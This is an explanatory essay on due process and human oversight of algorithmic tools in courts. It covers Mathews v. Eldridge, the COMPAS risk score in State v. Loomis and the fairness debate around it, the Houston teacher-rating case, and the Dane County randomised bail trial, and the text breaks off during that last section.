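# Human oversight of AI tools in legal decisions, and what due process requires of them

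## Due process and the reasons for keeping a human decision-maker

Courts now receive risk scores for defendants, DNA results from interpretation software, facial recognition matches, alerts from gunshot detectors and text from language models. Nearly everywhere, the law still leaves the decision to a person, such as the judge who passes sentence or the officer who makes an arrest. This is usually called human oversight, an arrangement in which a person with authority and information can check, reject or override a system's output before it takes effect.

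In the United States, the standard for judging such arrangements is due process, the government's constitutional duty to use a fair procedure before it takes a person's liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment places this duty on the federal government and the Fourteenth on the states. The European counterpart is the right to a fair trial. According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a commentary on the Fourteenth Amendment, the rules protect people from mistaken or unjustified losses. The government may still imprison people and stop their benefits, but it must take care that it has the right person and the right facts, and let that person argue otherwise.

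### The elements of a fair procedure

Due process first requires notice, which means the state must tell people what it proposes to do in enough detail for them to see how they might prevent it. A letter containing only a risk category would not do this for many readers, since it gives them nothing to dispute. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*, a proposal for the courts of one Australian state, recommends that courts also tell people when AI makes or materially influences a decision that significantly affects their rights.

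Outside criminal law, the US Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether a person can demand the government's evidence in advance. It once said, in a non-binding passage, that when official action seriously injures someone and depends on facts, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it to be untrue. With software, it is also unclear what counts as evidence. It could be the output alone, the output together with the input data and test results, or even the source code (the program's human-readable instructions), which vendors often protect as a trade secret.

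The person then needs a chance to challenge the case while a challenge can still change the result. When an important decision depends on disputed facts, due process almost always gives people the right to cross-examine the witnesses against them. The traditional argument for cross-examination is that witnesses forget, lie or bear grudges. Software does none of these things, but it can run on bad data or contain a coding mistake, and the person then has to question the people who built, tested or operated it. Those questions are hard to frame. The Law Commission of Ontario, whose work the Victorian Law Reform Commission draws on, says a litigant may have to examine the training data, the weighting of variables, the code and the quality of the testing, among other things. It thinks even the best-funded parties would struggle to do this.

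The decision-maker must be impartial and must hold the power to decide. American courts presume that officials are honest, so whoever objects bears the burden of proof but does not have to prove actual prejudice. In a case Justia describes, a company chairman spent $3 million to help elect a state judge, who then joined a 3–2 ruling that overturned a $50 million verdict against the company. The Supreme Court considered the judge's position rather than state of mind and found a serious risk of bias. The law must also have given the person or body the power to make the decision in question, and no legislature has given a software vendor the power to sentence anyone.

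Reasons connect the decision to the hearing. The decision must rest only on the law and on evidence that the parties had a chance to address. The decision-maker should state the grounds for the decision and the evidence behind it, though the statement can be short.

Appellate review has the weakest constitutional basis of these elements. Due process might not require any review by a court, and most rights of appeal come from statutes. But where an appeal exists, judges count it in favour of the earlier procedure.

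### Mathews v. Eldridge and the weighing of safeguards

Few procedures contain all of these elements in full. In Mathews v. Eldridge, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to determine what process a particular situation requires. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended. It gave its reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His payments stopped after July. He sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing first, as welfare recipients had been since Goldberg v. Kelly (1970).

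By six votes to two, the Court ruled against him. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, together with the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would cost.

Eldridge's interest was substantial. A claimant in his position waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing, and a disabled person could hardly find work in the meantime. But he would receive back pay if he won, and eligibility did not depend on poverty, whereas a welfare recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting. On the second factor, the Court thought that disability decisions turned mostly on written medical reports and seldom on whether a witness was truthful. Claimants could also see the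 whole file and answer it in writing, so the Court expected an oral hearing to prevent few additional mistakes. It weighed that small benefit against the cost of holding many more hearings and of paying benefits to ineligible people while they waited.

The Court measured the risk of error across the generality of cases, leaving rare exceptions aside. Under that reasoning, a software tool with a low average error rate is easier to defend, even if its mistakes fall mostly on one small group. The parties cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed, but the Court called such figures relevant but not controlling. Claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misread the file.

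An invented case shows how the factors apply when a program makes the mistake. A county pays a tenant named Dunn $200 a week in housing aid because her income is low. A program compares the aid rolls with payroll records, attributes another J. Dunn's wages to her, and stops the payments. The only explanation in her letter is "income above limit".

Dunn's interest is stronger than Eldridge's, since back pay next year will not undo an eviction. For the risk of error, suppose the county has validated the program, meaning it tested the program on cases with known answers under realistic conditions, and found that 4 in every 100 stops are wrong. At 10,000 stops a year, 400 households would lose aid by mistake. A letter that named the employer and the wages, with two weeks to reply, would let most of them spot the mistake at once. The source code would help Dunn less, because the wage record alone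 shows the error, but a claimant whose income the program had added up wrongly would need to know the formula. As for the government's interest, two more weeks of aid would cost $400 a case, or $4 million a year, of which $3.84 million would go to people with no right to it.

The Court did not say how to weigh those millions against the 400 households, so two judges could reach different results. But Dunn's need is so close to that of the welfare recipients in Goldberg that she would have a strong claim to the fuller letter and probably to a hearing before the payments stop.

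### Disclosure, confrontation and Article 6

Courts apply the three-factor test in civil and administrative cases. In criminal procedure, they ask whether a practice offends fundamental fairness, and several more specific rights provide much of the protection.

Due process requires the prosecution to disclose material evidence that favours the defence. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the prosecution had withheld a statement in which Brady's companion admitted to the actual killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence after a defence request violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions dropped the need for a request.

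The Sixth Amendment also gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under the current rule, as described in the UNC School of Government's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026), prosecutors cannot use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defence had an earlier chance to cross-examine. A statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to establish facts for a criminal case. Prosecutors cannot easily avoid the rule by sending a substitute witness. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Confrontation Clause covers an absent laboratory analyst's statements when another expert repeats them in court and they support that expert's opinion only if they are true.

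In Europe, the central text is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, adds two elements that the article implies, a reasoned judgment and equality of arms between the parties. Criminal defendants are also presumed innocent and must have the time and resources to prepare a defence.

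### Why courts pair tools with people

Speed is the plainest argument for the tools. Software can search case law, sort documents and suggest an outcome in the small, repetitive disputes that fill court backlogs. In a UNESCO survey that Peluso Lopes cites, 44% of people working in justice systems already used generative AI in their work. Consistency is another attraction, since a fixed formula gives the same score for the same facts on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon. (Language models are less dependable in this respect, because their answers to the same question can vary.)

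Even without AI tools, judges make biased decisions. Psychologists have found that judges, like other people, interpret evidence to fit what they already believe, and that racial and gender stereotypes can influence their decisions. These effects appear in bail amounts, assessments of witnesses and the severity of sentences. Peluso Lopes accepts these findings but rejects the conclusion that courts should automate, because software has its own errors and biases, which are often harder to detect, and one faulty program can repeat its mistake in every case where it is used. On the other side, the Supreme Court of Victoria told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that a court that declines a tool keeps its existing human errors and should count those as a risk too. Both points are sound, so the useful comparison is between a judge with the tool and the same judge without it.

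The first argument for keeping a human decision-maker is legal authority. Constitutions and statutes give particular people the power to judge, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission recommends that courts not use AI for judicial decisions at all. Authority also brings accountability, because the judge signs the order and can face an appeal or a complaint. Nobody can discipline a program, and its vendor may have no part in the case.

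People can also take in information that the tool never receives, as when a caseworker makes a phone call. A program calculates from a fixed set of inputs, and a questionnaire may have no box for a fact that matters. Examples include Eldridge's correction about his spine and Dunn's protest that she has never worked for the employer in question.

Finally, a person can listen to an objection and answer it. In laboratory studies from the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker found that people judged a procedure fairer when it gave them more control over presenting their side, whether or not they won. Later research on real hearings found the same. These studies measured how fair a procedure feels, and a litigant may feel heard by a judge who then simply adopts the tool's score.

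Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, goes further on similar grounds, arguing that when a machine's statement replaces an analyst's testimony, the prosecution should have to produce a live witness closely connected to the system or lose the evidence, because dignity demands that a human accuser face the accused. Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, reports that courts have almost universally refused to recognise a right to confront machine-generated evidence. The UNC School of Government's *Machine-Generated Data, Lab Tests, and the Confrontation Clause* (2025) describes a January 2025 ruling in which the North Carolina Supreme Court took that view of automatically generated phone records. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Coleman's proposal also has a practical problem, because a witness who cannot explain how the system reached its result would do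 more for dignity than for accuracy. Coleman partly addresses this by making knowledge of the system one of the marks of a suitable witness.

All of these arguments assume a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should raise doubt. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that human intervention can produce worse results than the system alone, either because people accept its suggestions blindly or because they reject them on principle. Researchers have run a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, on how judges use advice. The European Union's AI Act makes awareness of automation bias part of a legal duty.

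In the terms of Mathews v. Eldridge, a human check is an additional safeguard, and its probable value is a question of fact, separate from the reliability of the tool. If Dunn's county hires a caseworker who approves every stop, all 400 wrongful stops remain and the county must also pay the caseworker's salary. Whether a check works depends partly on what options the person has, what data they see, how much time they get, and what liability they carry for the result (Wagner et al., 2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, also says that effective oversight depends on its design. It wants more formal and robust checks where the risk to individuals is high, and sets this out as a checklist (EDPS, 2026).

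### Who checks, who decides and who reviews

"A human in the loop" can refer to people with different jobs. The person who checks an output works closest to the software. This may be a detective who compares a facial recognition candidate with the original image, or an analyst who reads the result of a DNA program. Both have to judge whether the output is right, and to do that they need the underlying material as well as the result.

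The person who decides has a broader task and often knows less about the tool. A sentencing judge considers a risk score along with everything else in the file and decides what to do. Even a judge who does this very well may have no way to know whether someone entered the defendant's record correctly.

A reviewer sees the decision after the harm may already have happened, and commonly works from a record that others have made. Eldridge's case involved no algorithm, but people filled each of these roles. A state team of a physician and a lay evaluator decided that his disability had ended, and a federal examiner checked the finding before the payments stopped. Had he appealed, an administrative law judge could have heard new evidence. A court could then have reviewed the case, but by statute it would have had to accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. Such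 a review could miss a mistake that nobody noticed early and that left no trace in the file. The danger grows when each person assumes that someone else has done the checking, as when an appeal court trusts the judge, who trusted the analyst, who trusted the program.

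## State v. Loomis: a secret risk score at sentencing

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. The leading American ruling on using risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis went to prison after a judge cited his score, and neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the software had calculated it. The court upheld the sentence but set conditions on how judges may use such scores.

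### The score in the presentence report

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him as a repeat offender with five crimes, including recklessly endangering safety and two firearms offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. In a plea agreement, he admitted attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them when sentencing him for the two he admitted.

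The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which included an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the defendant from one to ten on pretrial risk, general risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

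Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. The presentence report included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them. Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because he inferred an "extremely high risk" of reoffending from Loomis's history, supervision record and risk assessment. He imposed terms totaling eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

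Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that courts did not know how COMPAS compared a defendant with its reference population, or even which state that population came from. Horne denied the request and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

### Accuracy, group data and gender

Loomis's main objection was that he could not check the score. Wisconsin defendants have a due process right to a sentence based on accurate information, which includes a right to review the presentence report. Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or turns them into a score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that Loomis and the judge had seen the same report. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including one recording 12 previous arrests, and according to Northpointe's guide,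 the scores came largely from criminal history. Loomis could therefore correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

This deals with errors in the data but not in the formula. Loomis could spot an arrest that was not his, just as the tenant Dunn could spot another person's wages in her file, but he could not tell whether COMPAS gave 12 arrests too much weight. The 21 answers also may not have been the whole input, because ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe derived its set of scores from 137 questions. The company gave the reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations. Loomis also could not demand the reliability test that judges apply to expert evidence at trial, because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not cover sentencing.

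He also objected that he had a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS describes groups. The program estimates a defendant's risk by comparing him with people who have similar records. According to the state's Department of Corrections, someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even without a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it thought that a judge who considered the score along with other factors would have more information and could fit the sentence to the person better. It expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the defendant, as the department expects its staff to do in about 10% of cases.

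The objection is weaker than it appears, because a judge who predicts reoffending without software also generalises from earlier offenders, only less explicitly. A sentence is individual when the judge also considers facts that the questionnaire leaves out, and the court's answer depends on judges doing so.

Loomis's last objection was to COMPAS's use of gender. Because the program's method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis said that it counted gender as a cause of crime. The State said that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not settle this dispute, but held that using gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women and scores that ignored the difference would be inaccurate for both. It also found no proof that Horne had relied on gender.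 Even an accurate generalisation about men and women can violate equal protection, but Loomis had not brought that claim, so the court did not decide it.

### The conditions the court set

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or setting the terms of probation. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone is supervised in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

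Every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and give the judge five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
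- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

The court meant the list to change with the evidence, so a completed Wisconsin study would remove or alter the fourth caution.

The limits are hard to apply together. For Loomis, ruling out probation meant prison, so the judge could consider the score if the decision was described as ruling out probation, but not if it was described as choosing prison. The court avoided this difficulty by finding that Horne had given the score "little or no weight", and it pointed to his statement that the sentence would have been the same without it. But Horne made that statement after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and a judge can sincerely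 misjudge how much a score influenced him. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that may be just as hard to apply in a real hearing.

### Discounting a score without its error rate

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. To do that, a judge would need to know how well the tool separates people who will reoffend from people who won't. In a hypothetical group of 200 defendants who look alike on paper, half will reoffend. One tool labels 65 of the future reoffenders high risk, along with 30 of the others. Of those 95 people, 68% will reoffend, so the label should raise a judge's estimate from 50% to 68%. A worse tool labels the same 65 reoffenders but also 55 of the others, so its label should raise the estimate only to 54%. The two tools' reports would look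 identical, and the judge could not tell from any of the five cautions which tool had produced the report.

The caution about minority offenders is even harder to act on. The court implied that a judge should perhaps trust a high score less when the defendant is Black, but did not say how much less or whether the concern is correct. The justices admitted in a footnote that they could not evaluate the research, which left trial judges to do it with less time and fewer resources.

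The research cited in the case was mixed. New York had found the accuracy of its COMPAS recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates. A 2010 study there concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although its violence scale fell below the conventional standard. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2016) argued in its brief that COMPAS was accurate, valid and reliable, but Wisconsin had not finished testing it on its own population.

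Using the score as confirmation, as Horne said he had done, is also a problem because COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, which the judge already has in the file. If a judge counts 12 arrests against a defendant and then treats a high score as independent support, the arrests count twice. A judge could correct for this only by knowing how much the arrests contributed to the score.

When a risk score changes the sentence, the judge needs to know how often it is wrong. If the other factors would have produced the same sentence, a bad score does little harm, but it also contributes nothing to the decision. In the court's defence, judges routinely weigh other evidence that has no known error rate, such as a letter from an employer, though they have some experience of why such letters may be unreliable and can question the employer. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) went further, arguing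 soon after the ruling that the court had failed to protect due process.

Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. This would have given an appeal court something to review, but a judge cannot explain strengths and weaknesses that nobody has disclosed. Abrahamson recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe on the tool's history and accuracy, although she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

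Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the evidence on how much risk scores sway judges in practice and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far (*Man and Machine*, 2026).

### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published the study that made COMPAS famous. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people the county had scored before trial and matched them with later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets, and grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

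For the main comparison they had 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| Had a higher-risk label and did reoffend, as a share of all with that label | 63% | 59% |

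The second row gives the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had wrongly flagged. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Larson and colleagues concluded that COMPAS made different mistakes about the two groups, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Their data also bear on Loomis's gender argument. About 61% of men with high scores reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women, so the same score meant different things for men and women in Broward County. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

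Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge who sees a label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. By that standard, the labels were about equally informative for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. ProPublica answered that the tool looked very different to the defendants it had wrongly labeled future criminals.

The study's sample also included too many reoffenders because of a mistake with the cutoff date, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes how often people labeled higher-risk reoffend, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica's criticism relied on.

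### Why both sides could be right

Both sides had described the same labels correctly. Northpointe started with the people whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk and counted how many reoffended. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and counted how many had the label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two results are linked by an equation that holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories:

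FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the proportion of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders labelled low risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 325 of them. With a PPV of 0.6, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so the tool also flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The tool flags 260 of the 400 people who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who do not, a false positive rate of about 29%. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but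 people who do not reoffend are about 1.5 times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

Better programming cannot remove this conflict, because as long as base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, at least one other term in the equation must differ between the groups. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 29% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss about 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reached a similar result for average scores, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists several later extensions. The equation does not justify the whole gap that ProPublica found, because the false negative rates in Broward County also differed, which widened the gap.

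Someone therefore has to choose which errors matter most. For detention, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favors equal false positive rates, because each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, and it argues that this kind of fairness is the one relevant to due process. The argument is appealing, but the rates can be equalized by raising the lower one. In the book's simulation, lowering one group's cutoff for a high-risk label raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the other group's. More people are wrongly labeled high-risk, and nobody in the other group benefits. Different cutoffs by race would also invite an equal protection challenge. The Wisconsin court did not choose between the measures and told judges only that the studies raised questions.

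In the Broward data, p measures rearrests rather than new crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) points out that reliable figures exist only for arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a prediction that matches the arrest data is not necessarily a better prediction of crime. Using methods designed to separate causes from correlations, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found racial bias in the COMPAS data, which models such as COMPAS made worse. They also argue that fairness constraints need not make predictions of crime less accurate. Their argument does not refute Chouldechova, because the equation holds for whatever outcome a tool predicts, but it does weaken the claim that a gap in false positive rates merely reflects a difference in behaviour.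 The lack of reliable figures for crimes committed also limits their own case, since nobody can say how large the true difference is.

### The Houston teachers' case

Ten months after *Loomis*, the federal district court for the Southern District of Texas reached a different result on another secret score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a union and several teachers challenged a program called EVAAS, which compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average and gave the teacher one of five ratings. The district used these ratings to define which teachers were "ineffective" and aimed to keep no more than 15% of those teachers.

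The software company SAS treated the program as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having more access than any teacher. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but said it would not promptly fix one, because a correction meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher and might change other teachers' ratings. The judge concluded from this that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

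The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. They could question the laboratory's director, but without the samples they could not check the result, and an appeal court held that this denied them due process. The Houston teachers were in the same position. The district argued that a rating was only "one factor" that a hearing officer might consider. The judge wrote that, given the district's policy of removing teachers with low ratings, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the ratings.

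He therefore let the procedural due process claim go to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal its program, because a public agency whose secret algorithm prevents a fair hearing can drop the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way to judge them, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. Their surviving claim depended on whether a teacher could find out that her score was wrong, not on whether EVAAS measured good teaching.

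The district settled in October 2017, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported, and the case did not go to trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge, and paid $237,000 in legal costs.

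The facts partly explain why the two cases came out differently. Loomis could see his own answers, and Horne could also consider Loomis's criminal record and the read-in charges, whereas Houston had built its dismissal policy around the score. Under Mathews v. Eldridge, though, Loomis would normally be due more protection, because years in prison are a greater loss than a teaching job. The main difference is that the Wisconsin court asked whether the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence, while the Houston court asked whether the person affected could test the score. Loomis would have had a much better chance under the Houston approach, provided he could show that the score had affected his sentence.

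### Loomis in later law

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The Houston judge who cited it described the score as a "non-determinative factor", which limits the ruling to cases where a court accepts that other reasons justified the sentence.

Loomis has remained influential partly because there are few other rulings on risk assessment algorithms. In *Predicting Future Criminals*, Lu (2025) described the precedent as still "relatively limited" and treated Loomis as a foundational framework, though only at state level. Northpointe, which now operates as Equivant, still provides limited documentation of how COMPAS works, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Researchers who have tried to reconstruct COMPAS think it resembles a simple weighted sum, which a court could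 examine quickly if the company disclosed the weights.

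## The Dane County trial: what happens when judges are given a risk score

In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin trusted judges to give a risk score only the weight it deserved, without evidence of how judges use such scores. A year later, Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, began the first randomised field trial of an algorithmic risk score in court, working with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School.

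The trial concerned bail. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner (a judicial officer whom most of the research calls a judge) holds a first hearing and chooses mainly between a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The choice does not fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay the bail and others remain in custody on an immigration hold despite a signature bond. But unnecessary cash bail can keep a legally innocent person in jail because they cannot pay a few hundred dollars.

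### The score and the experiment

The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the designers wanted a tool that needed no interview and would work anywhere in the United States. The PSA uses nine factors drawn from the person's age, current charge and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. The weights for these factors are added up to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The weights are public, so defendants in Dane County were not scored by a secret formula, as Loomis was.

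A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to produce a recommendation, which the commissioner may ignore.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomised the cases. A clerk numbered them in sequence, and court staff calculated the PSA for every case but printed it only when the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The commissioner and both lawyers received the printout, which showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In every case, the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes added facts about the person's job, family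 and years in the county.

Randomisation ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Most of the published analysis covers only the first hearing of each person arrested in the first twelve months, which comes to 1,891 cases, or about 40% of those in the trial.

### How much the printout changed

The published analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), compared the commissioners' decisions with the recommendations in both groups. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts in the longer version (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

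| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In the trial's counts, commissioners who had the PSA agreed with its recommendation in 75.5% of cases, and those who had not seen it agreed in 70%. The second group agreed that often because they were looking at much the same criminal record. The best measure of the PSA's influence is therefore the difference between the two rates, 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakenly gives 70% as the rate for judges who received the PSA.

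The printout raised the share of people given cash bail from 43% to 52% when the recommendation was cash bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% when the recommendation was a signature bond. The two shifts nearly cancelled out, so the total in the last row barely changes.

In one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, a man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured release.

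Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. That would widen an existing gap between the sexes, but the sample included only 400 women.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A change in decisions is an improvement only if fewer of them are wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of wrong decision. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble, such as a new arrest.

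The records show false negatives but not false positives, because once a commissioner has set cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study that grades bail decisions. Researchers can't solve it by assuming that people given cash bail would have behaved like released people with the same record, because the commissioner may have seen a warning sign that isn't in the database.

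Randomisation offers a way round the problem. A coin flip, in effect, created the two groups, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both. Some of those people get a signature bond and are visible as correct releases, or true negatives (TN). The rest get cash bail and are the hidden false positives (FP). Since the two shares add up to the same total in each group, any rise in one must equal the fall in the other:

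FP(with printout) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with printout)

The counts in Imai and colleagues' first analysis illustrate the method, with a new arrest as the outcome. Without the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and were not arrested again, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although its rate in either group cannot be known. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so wrong decisions fell by about 1.7 points in total.

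Chance could easily produce a difference that small. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 9 points fewer wrong decisions to nearly 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, found no significant change for new arrests, arrests for violent crime or missed court dates. They also found none when they looked separately at white people, non-white people, men and women. The result rules out a large effect on bail decisions in Dane County, but the data fit a modest gain or loss as well as they fit no effect.

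The method also assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. The man in the PBS report heard the commissioner mention the PSA aloud, but that seems unlikely to have changed whether he turned up for trial. A more serious worry is that commissioners who had read hundreds of printouts might have started to reason the same way in cases without one, which would hide some of the effect. Imai and colleagues tested for spillovers between cases and found evidence against them.

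### What the score would have done alone

Commissioners did not have to follow the recommendation, but staff calculated it for every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate what would have happened if it had always decided the outcome. The decision would have changed only where the commissioner and the recommendation disagreed. Among the cases without a printout, the commissioner allowed a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail in 195, and the records show how those people behaved. In another 89, the commissioner set cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved with a signature bond.

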